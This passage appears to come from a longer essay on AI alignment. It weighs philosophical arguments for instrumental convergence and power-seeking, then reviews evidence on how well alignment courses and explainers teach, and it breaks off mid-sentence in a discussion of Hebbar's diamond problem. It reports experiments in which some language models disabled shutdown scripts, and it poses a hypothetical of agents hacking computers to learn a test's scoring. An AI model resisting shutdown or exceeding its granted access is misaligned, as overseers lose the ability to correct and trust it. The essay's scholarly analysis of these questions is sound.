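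Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in 2023. They assumed that a trained system ends up with one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received, and proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that it would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training does not determine how the system values outcomes it never encountered, so a majority like the one in the end-state example can reappear among those outcomes. In a forum exchange, Elstner accepted that Turner's theorems concern a selection from many possible agents, but cited Krakovna's work as support for the stronger view that an individual trained agent will probably seek power. That support is presumably weaker for a system whose training covered shutdown thoroughly.

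### The case for the thesis

The strongest recent defence, Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Tarsney models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he allows any probability distribution over utilities that treats all outcomes alike and rules out only indifference between all of them.

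In Tarsney's simplest definition, one branch of the tree gives more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful branch. Sometimes the extra lotteries extend the old ones in every direction, as they might if extra money raised the agent's chance of success at anything it tried. The agent is then almost certain to choose more power, and it will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

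Gallow had warned against defining power in a way that makes it useful by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is always worth having, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will seek those. Tarsney grants that his first proofs are elementary but thinks they matter, because they show when an agent would take risks for power and because they cover other items on the usual list of convergent goals. With some idealisation, survival takes away none of an agent's options, because a living agent can always do nothing. Free information takes away none either, because the agent can ignore it.

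Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, which limits what these results predict. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. On the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first branch, because it guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives one with probability 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second branch, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither branch gives more power in a sense that would predict the choice of an agent we know nothing about. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of options by power can serve as a convergent goal.

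The difficulty shrinks for agents that could get nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty can satisfy almost any preference, so such power would be worth seeking for most goals unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the alternatives were already very good. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, but more about an agent with a good chance of overcoming everyone. This is the best version of the case because the thesis is then most informative about the systems that worry people most. He writes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

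He does not claim that real systems will have random goals. He says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of a system.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow also assumes random desires, but finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which of her choices we could predict with better than even odds. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would keep her alive or bring her resources.

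When there are more acts, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected. She also tends to choose acts that will give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and he calls the thesis "mostly false".

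The bias towards later choices is the same effect that makes staying on best in three quarters of cases in the end-state example. To show that it isn't a bias towards survival, Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with at least one round, so if Sia settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, risking her life for the sake of more choices.

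Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly about how finely to describe an outcome. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that an agent that stays alive and does nothing can get the same outcome as one that is dead. Gallow allows Sia to care about what she did as well as what resulted, so being switched off and sitting idle are different outcomes, and she might prefer either. Real agents face such choices. A machine that wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, might not want to stop calculating to seize more computers.

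Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. The agent could still be more likely to seek power than not, but we could no longer be certain that it would. He says that a full answer would need another paper, so the point remains unsettled.

Other philosophers dispute the parts of the thesis that look safest. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow regards goal preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether existing accounts are adequate.

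### From more options to catastrophe

Thorstad challenges the inference from the theorems to disaster. Tarsney was answering both Gallow and an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave.

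Suppose the agent in the end-state example can choose between A, B and C outside Dreamland and nine ways of counting sheep inside it. If the twelve rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the highest is in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The same reasoning that predicted the agent would avoid shutdown therefore predicts that it will choose to count sheep three times out of four.

A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger by adding more sheep. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see no important difference between the nine ways of counting sheep, and would value them all about as much as shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but he points out that the defender would then have to give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

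The second answer seems right to me as common sense, and it doesn't necessarily refute the thesis. A goal could probably depend on more differences among the outcomes available to a working machine than among nine patterns of sheep. But that is an assumption about which goals are likely. The theorem doesn't establish it, so a defender who relies on it has to argue for it separately.

Thorstad also questions whether an agent could easily have had the same values assigned to different outcomes. In his example, he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street, and he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In three quarters of the rearrangements of those numbers, a crime has the highest value, but nobody would conclude that he was lucky not to be a criminal. His upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made most of those arrangements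 very unlikely. He expects a superintelligent system to also learn enough about morality to avoid the worst arrangements.

A critic may feel that Thorstad assumes training can be relied on for this, which is the main question in AI alignment. His evidence from language models is also weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. But what a model says it would do may not match what it does when it has a task and the means to act. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering people would be unlikely to reveal it.

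His distinction between some power and catastrophic power is harder to answer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to it, and say that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation. They make the same point about nation-states, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. None of the theorems described here shows how much power an agent would want, or what it would sacrifice to get it.

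### Experiments on shutdown

Tests of language models can provide a kind of evidence that proofs and thought experiments cannot. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave several models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. Some models sometimes altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on the problems. A few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

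News of this spread quickly as evidence that AI systems had acquired a survival drive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected a simpler cause. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not do both. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering.

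In Palisade's later experiments, some models still interfered with shutdown under clearer instructions. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording, including whether the prompt suggested that the model would never run again. Conflicting instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. The experiments are good evidence that some models will sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism in an artificial setting, but much weaker evidence about why. Companies have since replaced many of the models involved.

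Instrumental convergence is about survival as a means to other goals, so a drive to survive for its own sake would not confirm it. A model that disabled the script only when a shutdown would interrupt its task would fit the thesis better than one that did so after finishing. Even then, the experimenters would have to vary the task widely, because one model protecting its progress on maths problems would not show how agents with very different goals behave. If the interference disappeared whenever the instructions were clear, the model might have misjudged what its users wanted.

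The same caution applies to less artificial cases. Suppose AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. Agents in a single test cannot show that systems with very different final goals would seek the same things, though readers might call the break-in instrumental convergence because the agents gained access that nobody had given them.

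### How explainers state the thesis

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the thesis in the memorable remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This is a short argument, and Russell doesn't suggest that anyone has proved a theorem or run an experiment. It is also only about what would be useful to the robot. A reader who concludes that the robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off has made the same inference as Bostrom, perhaps without noticing.

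The EA Forum wiki entry *Instrumental convergence thesis* describes its subject as a hypothesis in its opening sentence. An editor replaced "alleged" with "hypothesised", which is less dismissive but still shows that the matter is not settled. The opening sentence covers only a broad class of advanced systems, but the entry then says that all intelligent agents would be expected to converge on goals such as self-preservation, because no agent could achieve anything in the future without it. Bostrom's claim was also limited to a wide range of goals, and a system whose only goal was to be shut down would be an obvious exception to the stronger version. A reader who remembers the argument about self-preservation better than the opening sentence will come away thinking that instrumental convergence is an established law that applies to every intelligent agent.

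Some readers don't want the difference between an argument and an established result spelled out. In the forum thread *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, one commenter was ready to show a piece of writing to "the curious layperson" until it moved from informal but compelling arguments to a demand for formal proof. An argument can be a good reason to worry without a proof, and it would be unreasonable to demand one about machines nobody has built. But a layperson who finds the argument compelling still needs to know that its conclusion isn't an established result.

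*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an overview for readers with some technical background, distinguishes its kinds of evidence more clearly. It attributes the thesis to Bostrom, quotes Russell's line about coffee, then describes Turner's theorem and some experiments. In one, agents disabled their off-switches, and in another, language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. The overview warns that punishing a system for seeking power might teach it to seek it discreetly.

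It also introduces Turner's theorem as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, so a newcomer could easily conclude that Turner proved what Bostrom argued. The next sentence says that the proof concerns optimal policies for random reward functions. A specialist will see that the proof therefore leaves out every system whose developers chose its rewards with some care, but a newcomer may take "random" to mean "typical".

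## What has been measured among alignment readers, and how to test for the illusion

Nobody knows how many newcomers misapply "inner misalignment" or mistake the argument for instrumental convergence for an established result. A search found no controlled studies comparing alignment readers' confidence with their performance, though some may exist. Published evaluations by researchers and course organisers mostly measure whether people changed their minds, enjoyed the material or went on to work in the field.

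### Confidence after an evening at Harvard

The best evidence about newcomers' confidence comes from a public event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers that 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5.

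The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before. They accounted for nearly half of the total rise in confidence, while the other 74 gained only about 0.2 on average.

Both learning and an illusion of understanding would produce this pattern. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), which they interpret as a sense of greater clarity. A person with an illusion of understanding also feels that clarity. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the estimates can't be checked for accuracy, and the survey had no questions about the arguments themselves.

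There was also no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument might have changed their idea of what counts as "a little". Average confidence afterward was only at the midpoint of the scale, so the typical attendee did not leave feeling certain.

### Experiments that measured opinions

Unlike the Harvard survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned participants, who were AI experts and mostly academics, to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a news article about the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs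 if they behave badly". The texts had no clear effect, but only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The ratings also measured agreement, and an expert can understand an argument and still disagree with it.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew various terms. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Field did not test whether that 21% could explain or apply the idea. An illusion of understanding would inflate self-rated familiarity, so these figures can't show whether the experts had one.

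Experts who said they knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the alignment literature. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature. The correlation also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Work on the general public has also concentrated on opinions. *Paper Summary The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk* describes ten surveys, each of 50 people who saw an article or video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This shows the material was persuasive, but people can be persuaded by an argument they could not repeat.

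### What courses record

Courses could measure understanding more easily, because they have their students for weeks and often mark their work. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course at a Japanese university that aimed to teach students to distinguish outer from inner alignment. Its "knowledge outcomes" are self-ratings by 19 of the 35 students. Of those 19, 84% said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. The teachers also graded presentations and project reports, but they did not compare the grades with the self-ratings. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quiz students before and after the course or have the reports assessed blind, and they recommend doing both.

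Longer programmes for aspiring researchers often ask participants to rate themselves at the beginning and the end. In ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety, participants' average rating of their own competence in interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10. Their average rating for evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3. In the summer 2023 round of MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, scholars reported that the breadth of their AI safety knowledge had grown by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale.

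These ratings don't show that ARENA taught more, because the programmes asked about different things and people's standards change as they learn. A scholar who arrives thinking the field is small might give themselves a 6, learn a great deal, including how much more there is to know, and still give themselves a 6. Another scholar's rating could rise by three points because they had learned the vocabulary. The programmes would need a test to distinguish between these two scholars.

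BlueDot Impact has published detailed figures on enjoyment and careers. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that the course's core materials averaged 4.35 out of 5 across more than 6,000 ratings. Videos were rated slightly higher than other core materials (4.5 against 4.3). One participant wrote that a video had "Cleared up some confusions I'd had for months to years." This may well be true, but students in the physics experiment also felt they had understood a video that taught them something false. A high rating for videos could therefore mean that they teach well or that they are easy to watch.

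According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 18 of the 342 people on that year's course were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were by 2024. BlueDot thinks most of a group of 20 would not be in the field without the course. MATS has also surveyed its alumni about their jobs and publications. These figures matter to an organisation that wants to bring people into the field, but they are poor evidence of understanding, because an employer may hire someone for their programming, and a person who understood the course well may have decided that the work wasn't for them.

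The only programme in this group known to have set an exam is ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for mostly undergraduate students in 2022. Woodside writes in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students mostly did well on the final exam in deep learning, and that their exam results and written responses on safety suggest "they had some grasp of the material". He gives no scores. The 63 graduates also completed a survey, in which 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem and one said less important. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could have compared students' answers with their exam results, even if it had asked how well they understood inner misalignment. Putting the same code number on each student's survey and exam would have allowed this comparison without revealing names.

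### Two accounts from inside the field

Some people have described how alignment ideas misled or constrained them. One graduate of MATS left the programme believing that language models are fairly safe as long as developers use little reinforcement learning. He thought of a language model as a simulator, which imitates the people who wrote its training text but has no goals of its own. He therefore believed that a lightly fine-tuned model could become a superhuman research assistant and stay harmless, and he told this to an audience of people learning about alignment.

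He later decided he had been wrong. A system that could do original research would need to choose actions for their results, however its developers had trained it, and he had been thinking of models that could not yet do such research. He blamed the ideas in circulation at the time and his own eagerness to draw lessons from whichever technology was performing best.

Other people in the field disagreed about whether he had corrected a mistake. One had met many people with the same belief and thought the simulator frame encouraged it. Another thought his new view was probably further from the truth than his old one. His account is good evidence that a person can leave a serious training programme, teach an idea to newcomers and later feel that he had not thought it through. It is weaker evidence of an illusion of understanding, because people also change their minds about arguments they understood.

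The other account comes from a comment under Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*, where a reader suggested that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have done more harm than good because it introduced many ways of specifying a problem that were then "hard to think around". Asked for examples, the reader named Bostrom's division of superintelligence into three kinds (faster minds, groups of minds and better minds) and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Another commenter had the same worry about the terms "objective" and "reward". This commenter wanted to develop their own concepts but found that working alone was slow, gave them little feedback and made it harder to keep up with the field.

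These readers complained of a different problem from overestimating their understanding. Someone could explain all three kinds of superintelligence, classify new examples correctly and still struggle to imagine a fourth. That is a real drawback of learning a frame, but a test of confidence and accuracy would not detect it. A researcher would have to ask people to divide up the problem themselves and see whether those who had read Bostrom produced fewer alternatives.

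Everyone in these accounts had noticed a problem, or thought they had, so more accounts like these would not show how common the illusion is.

### A test that would settle the matter

An experiment could randomly assign newcomers to read an alignment explainer, a technical text on alignment of the same length, or a text on an unrelated subject. The two alignment texts should cover the same points. Otherwise, a difference between their readers could come from the content rather than the writing.

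Everyone would then rate how well they understood inner misalignment and instrumental convergence. Next, they would explain how training can produce a system with the wrong goal, classify cases that appeared in neither text, and sort claims by how well established they are, before rating themselves again. The three tasks would each require more than knowing a definition. Markers who did not know what each person had read could check the explanations for specific steps: two policies earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot favour either, and they behave differently in a new situation.

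The sorting task could include a definition, a theorem about random rewards, an experiment on shutdown and an argument that a superintelligent system would take power from humanity. Readers would not have to judge whether the argument is correct. Specialists who disagree about its conclusion should still be able to agree that the conclusion rests on an argument.

For the cases and the claims, people would give an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it was right. If *c* is a person's confidence in an answer and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

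overconfidence = mean *c* − mean *a*.

Here is an invented example of the results:

| Text | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Technical text | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Unrelated text | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The control group, which read the unrelated text, was overconfident by 10 points without learning anything about alignment. The explainer's readers were overconfident by 30 points, so the explainer accounts for 20 of them. The technical text accounts for only 5 points of its readers' overconfidence, so most of the explainer's effect would come from the way it presents the subject. The explainer's readers did learn something, scoring 5 points higher than the controls, but they were 25 points more confident.

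If the explainer's readers had been no more overconfident than the controls, the hypothesis would have failed for that explainer, no matter how few questions they answered correctly.

Averages can hide a serious error. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a wrong answer and 10% confident in a right one. Their mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 50%, so their overconfidence is zero, even though they trusted the wrong answer. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy, (*c* − *a*)², captures this error. Lower scores are better, and this person scores 0.81, while someone who gave 50% both times would score 0.25.

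The researchers should also ask readers to predict their score before showing them any cases, because a reader might feel confident until they see the first case and realise that they don't know how to classify it. If readers predict 80%, are 55% confident in their answers and get 50% right, they began with an illusion and the test removed most of it. Writing an explanation can also lower people's confidence about unrelated things, so half of each group should classify the cases before explaining anything.

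Random assignment deals with regression to the mean, since it should affect all three groups alike. It does not guarantee a large enough sample. If overconfidence varies between readers with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is only a guess, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 20² ≈ 25.

Detecting a 5-point effect would require 16 times as many people, or about 390 in each group. A single course could have enough students for the first study, but the second would probably require an online panel or an explainer with a large audience.

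### Scoring cases on which experts disagree

Before the experiment, a panel of specialists should classify every case, with time to discuss their answers. The pull-request quiz showed that even full-time researchers can give conflicting answers when they answer hastily. Each case should also include the definition and the training objective, so that the control group has a fair chance and nobody loses marks for having learned a different definition. If nearly all the specialists then agree on a case, it has a right answer.

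Some cases should leave out the objective, so that the right answer is "it depends". A reader who is 90% sure that such a case is outer misalignment is overconfident, even if many specialists choose the same label.

If the panel still disagrees about a fully described case, the researchers could score each reader's confidence against the share of specialists who chose the same answer. Suppose 12 of 20 specialists say "outer" and eight say "inner". A reader who answers "outer" with 60% confidence matches the panel, while one who is 95% confident exceeds it by 35 points. This method rewards readers for knowing how disputed a question is, which is useful, but it treats the share of votes as the chance of being right. The researchers should report these cases separately and not use them to decide whether the explainer caused an illusion.

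### Three objections

The proposed measure is of overconfidence, and it has no pass mark. A pass mark would be unfair because an introduction is meant to give only partial understanding, and a half-hour film cannot prepare viewers to classify difficult cases. A viewer who gets 30% of the cases right and expects to get 30% right is not overconfident. In the invented example, the explainer's readers were overconfident because they were 80% confident but got only half the answers right, a score that may be respectable for beginners.

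Others might object that people reasonably rely on experts for most of what they believe. Someone can accept that a bridge is safe without being able to calculate the load, and a reader can take instrumental convergence seriously because well-informed people do. This is not an illusion if the reader knows they are relying on someone else. Readers in the experiment should therefore rate separately how likely a claim is to be true and how well they could explain or defend it. Answers to the confidence question at Harvard could not show whether an attendee had followed the argument or trusted the speaker.

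People who rely on experts also need to know which experts they are relying on and what other experts think. Kestin and Soares compare their audience, whose median estimate after the event was 70%, with AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median for a similar question was 5%. The comparison is rough, because the researchers answered more than two years earlier and were not told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Still, an attendee who answered 70% out of deference to experts was deferring to one speaker, and should know that many other specialists had given much lower estimates.

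The hardest objection to answer is that some errors come from an ambiguous concept rather than a reader's misunderstanding, because the reader and the marker may be using different definitions of "inner misalignment". Suppose a reader is 80% confident across ten cases and gets six right, which looks like 20 points of overconfidence. If two of the four "wrong" answers are right under another reasonable definition, the score rises to eight, which matches the reader's confidence.

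Printing the definition should prevent much of this, and specialists who did not help write the answers could also take the test. If they too were 80% confident but only 50% right, the researchers should suspect that the concept is ambiguous or their own marking is wrong before they fault the explainer. Readers can still be overconfident when a concept is ambiguous, because someone who understands that a term is ambiguous will be less sure how to apply it. An explainer that presents the term as settled makes the ambiguity harder to see.

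## Exercises and worked problems as a remedy

A test that measures the illusion of understanding might also reduce it. Readers who have to answer a question may find that they can't, or learn that their answer is wrong. Rereading an explainer seldom reveals either problem, though it does make the text feel easier.

The makers of the robot vacuum cleaner described earlier could not tell from its scores whether it had learned to head for dust or to follow walls. A reader could go over that example five times without asking what the makers should have done. An exercise could ask for one change to the training that would have made the two policies earn different rewards. A plausible wrong answer is to give two points per gram of dust instead of one, which doubles the reward for both policies. Scattering dust in the middle of the floor works, because only the first policy would collect it. A reader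 who suggested giving two points can then see their mistake, which was to think of reward as encouragement instead of a way of selecting between policies.

Someone has to show the reader when an answer is wrong. A reader who writes a wrong answer, such as "pay two points", and moves on has practised a mistake and may feel more confident than before.

### What the learning research measured

Retrieval practice is psychologists' term for recalling something from memory, as people do in a practice test. In the usual experiment, everyone studies the same material, then one group takes a practice test on it while another studies it again. Later, both groups take a final test. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* lists the averages from three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Those averages appear below with averages for two other methods.

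| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Practice tests against restudying (61 studies) | 0.50 |
| Retrieval practice against other ways of studying | 0.61 |
| Retrieval practice against restudying, when the final test requires transfer | 0.40 |
| Prompts to explain the material to oneself | 0.55 |
| Worked examples, on mathematics tests | 0.48 |

These figures do not show which method is best, because the comparison groups did different things. They also measure how much people learned, not how well they judged their own learning, so they cannot show whether any of these methods reduces the illusion of understanding.

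Most research on practice tests is about memory. As *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* points out, the practice test and the final test usually contain identical material. Someone who answers "What is instrumental convergence?" on Monday and again on Friday could show the benefit without being able to use the idea. The effect size of 0.40 is more relevant to alignment readers because it comes from final tests that differed from the practice in some way. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who practised retrieval would beat about 66% of people who restudied.

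How far practice carries over depends on the new task. Pan and Rickard (2018) found in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* that practice carried over well to new question formats, to questions requiring application or inference, and to medical diagnosis. It carried over poorly to material that people had studied but not practised. In a neuroscience course described in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, students practised filling in a missing word in a sentence about nerve fibres, and later did better on questions about a different part of the same sentence. The same review describes transfer to unrelated subjects as rare, if it happens at all. So a reader who practises classifying cases like CoinRun should get better at similar cases, but probably won't understand instrumental convergence any better, even if the same film explained both.

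Worked examples, which show every step of a solution, suit beginners. Beginners who face an unfamiliar problem may spend all their effort working out how to start and learn little about the method. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* describes the typical experiment, in which one group alternates between worked examples and problems while another only solves problems. Barbieri and colleagues screened 8,033 abstracts for their meta-analysis and kept 43 articles, 41 of them experimental, according to the University of Delaware. People who already know the method gain less from worked examples, and may even learn less than they would by solving the problems themselves. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

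A worked example in alignment could state the reward, describe two policies that would have earned it and a new situation in which they would behave differently, and only then apply a label, using a stated definition. The next example could leave one step for the reader. However, the evidence for this method comes from school and university mathematics, where the solutions are not in dispute.

Testing people straight after they study a worked example may add little. *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance* (van Gog, Kester and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that varied the kind of test, the problems and the participants. They found no evidence that testing improved later performance more than studying the examples again. A test could still show readers that they had not followed the example, even if it does not help them solve later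 problems.

The other method, self-explanation, means working out for yourself why a step follows or how two ideas connect. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists results from a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Prompts to self-explain had a larger effect when people were studying a text (0.79) than when they were solving problems (0.48) or studying worked examples (0.36). Prompts that made people think about a concept had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.19 for metacognitive prompts, which ask learners to reflect on their own thinking, although the second figure comes from three studies. In an explainer, asking readers "Do you follow so far?" may therefore help less than asking them why a vacuum cleaner that follows walls earned a full reward.

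Researchers have reached different conclusions about combining worked examples with prompts to self-explain. According to Learning and the Brain, Barbieri and colleagues found that students learned less, on average, when their worked examples came with these prompts, while Bisra's 0.36 suggests a modest benefit. Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used prompts with studies that did not, and those studies may have differed in other ways. Until further research resolves the disagreement, there is no strong reason to add a prompt to every worked example in a course that already uses them.

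*Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* explains that practice tests also seem to work better when people are shown the correct answer afterwards and when they can recall enough to get many questions right. Alignment exercises often meet neither condition.

### Ngo's exercises

*Alignment research exercises*, which Ngo published in 2022, contains a few dozen problems for people with about the background that the technical part of his course provides. He rated each problem's difficulty from one to three stars, ignoring length because many require reading a paper first. Some have standard answers in machine learning and others are open research questions. Ngo had not tried to solve them all, and he warned that his ratings might be very inaccurate.

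In a one-star problem, Ngo asks why a policy trained to imitate a person can do well for a short time but badly over a longer one, and how to fix this. The policy has seen only the situations that the person got into, so a small mistake can take it somewhere the person never went, where it has nothing to imitate and makes more mistakes. If each step carries a 1% chance of such a mistake and the policy never recovers, the probability that it is still on course is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% after 10 steps, but only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% after 200. Showing the policy how a person gets back on course would help. A reader who answers "because it isn't aligned" hasn't explained how the failure happens, and may notice this when trying to explain why the first ten steps go so well.

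In a two-star exercise, Ngo asks for a new way to test whether a neural network is planning. Researchers had already tested one network by giving it more time to "think" before it acted and seeing if it performed better. The exercise requires application because the reader has to find an observable sign of internal search, which the 2019 definition of inner misalignment depends on. For example, the reader could propose opening a shortcut in a maze the agent knows and seeing whether it takes the shortcut the first time. But an agent that habitually heads for any gap would also take it, so the reader would have to improve the test.

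One of the three-star problems is to rederive proofs from several papers. For two of the papers, the reader must also explain what the proofs assume about how optimal the agents are, and how those assumptions could fail in practice. This gives readers practice in recognising what kind of claim they have learned. A reader who did the same for Turner's theorem on power-seeking would be unlikely to quote it later as a fact about trained systems.

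### An exercise without an agreed answer

Another two-star problem is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem. In this approach, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and learns about them from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

Ngo linked to an answer that made several assumptions about agents and utility functions. One reader who followed the link could not connect these assumptions to the question, or to any reason to expect a robot trained in this way to kill someone. The reader's own answer was that such a robot can learn only what people can show or tell it, so the method is unlikely to work for superhuman systems, and nobody will use it to train them.

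Someone else might answer that a person's behaviour doesn't reveal their preferences unless we assume something about how people make mistakes. Suppose a woman eats biscuits every evening and says she wants to stop. A robot that assumes she does what she wants will conclude that she wants biscuits, and a robot that believes what she says will conclude that she doesn't. Both expect her to eat biscuits tomorrow, so watching her for another year won't show which robot is right.

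These are different objections. The reader's answer allows that the robot could learn well from a competent teacher, while the objection about biscuits doubts even that. A learner who wrote down one objection and found another behind the link could not tell whether they had made an error or just thought of a different one. The question also presupposes that the approach fails, so a learner who suspects that it might work has no way to say so.

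Some problems on the list avoid this trouble. In one, Ngo describes an old study in which researchers divided insects into groups and selected for smaller groups, to see if the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. Ngo then asks the reader to predict the outcome. In the flour-beetle experiments that fit this description, groups shrank partly because the beetles ate more of their eggs and young. A reader who predicted only restraint can see the mistake from the experimental results, without having to take Ngo's word for it.

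A marker could make the robot exercise usable by narrowing it. The reader would have to name one assumption that the approach needs and describe a case in which the robot does harm because the assumption is false. Two people could pass with different answers, but someone who wrote only that human values are too complicated to learn would fail. Ngo seems to have applied a similar standard when a commenter suggested that readers investigate the neurons of a network of their choice. He liked the direction but thought it would be hard for readers to know where to start or how much progress they were making.

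### Counting diamonds

Later in 2022, Vivek Hebbar set four problems that were closer to research assignments. He expected them to be difficult and recommended concentrating on one or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. For one problem, applicants had to choose a proposal for aligning AI, describe the training in concrete detail for a specific task, apply two or three arguments from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and look for loopholes in those arguments. For another, they had to summarise a technical post in up to 100 words and then say, in up to 100 more, what would have to be true of the world for its main idea to work.

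In the best known of the four, the applicant has a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and the machine only has to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. This removes two difficulties that people often blame for making alignment hard, limited computing power and the need to specify human values. Hebbar asked for detailed pseudocode, a program written partly in ordinary words, because "verbal descriptions often hide the true difficulty of specifying a component".

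A fluent answer comes quickly. The computer should predict the result of every possible plan, count the diamond in each predicted future and carry out the plan that yields the most. In symbols, it should choose the plan *p* that maximises

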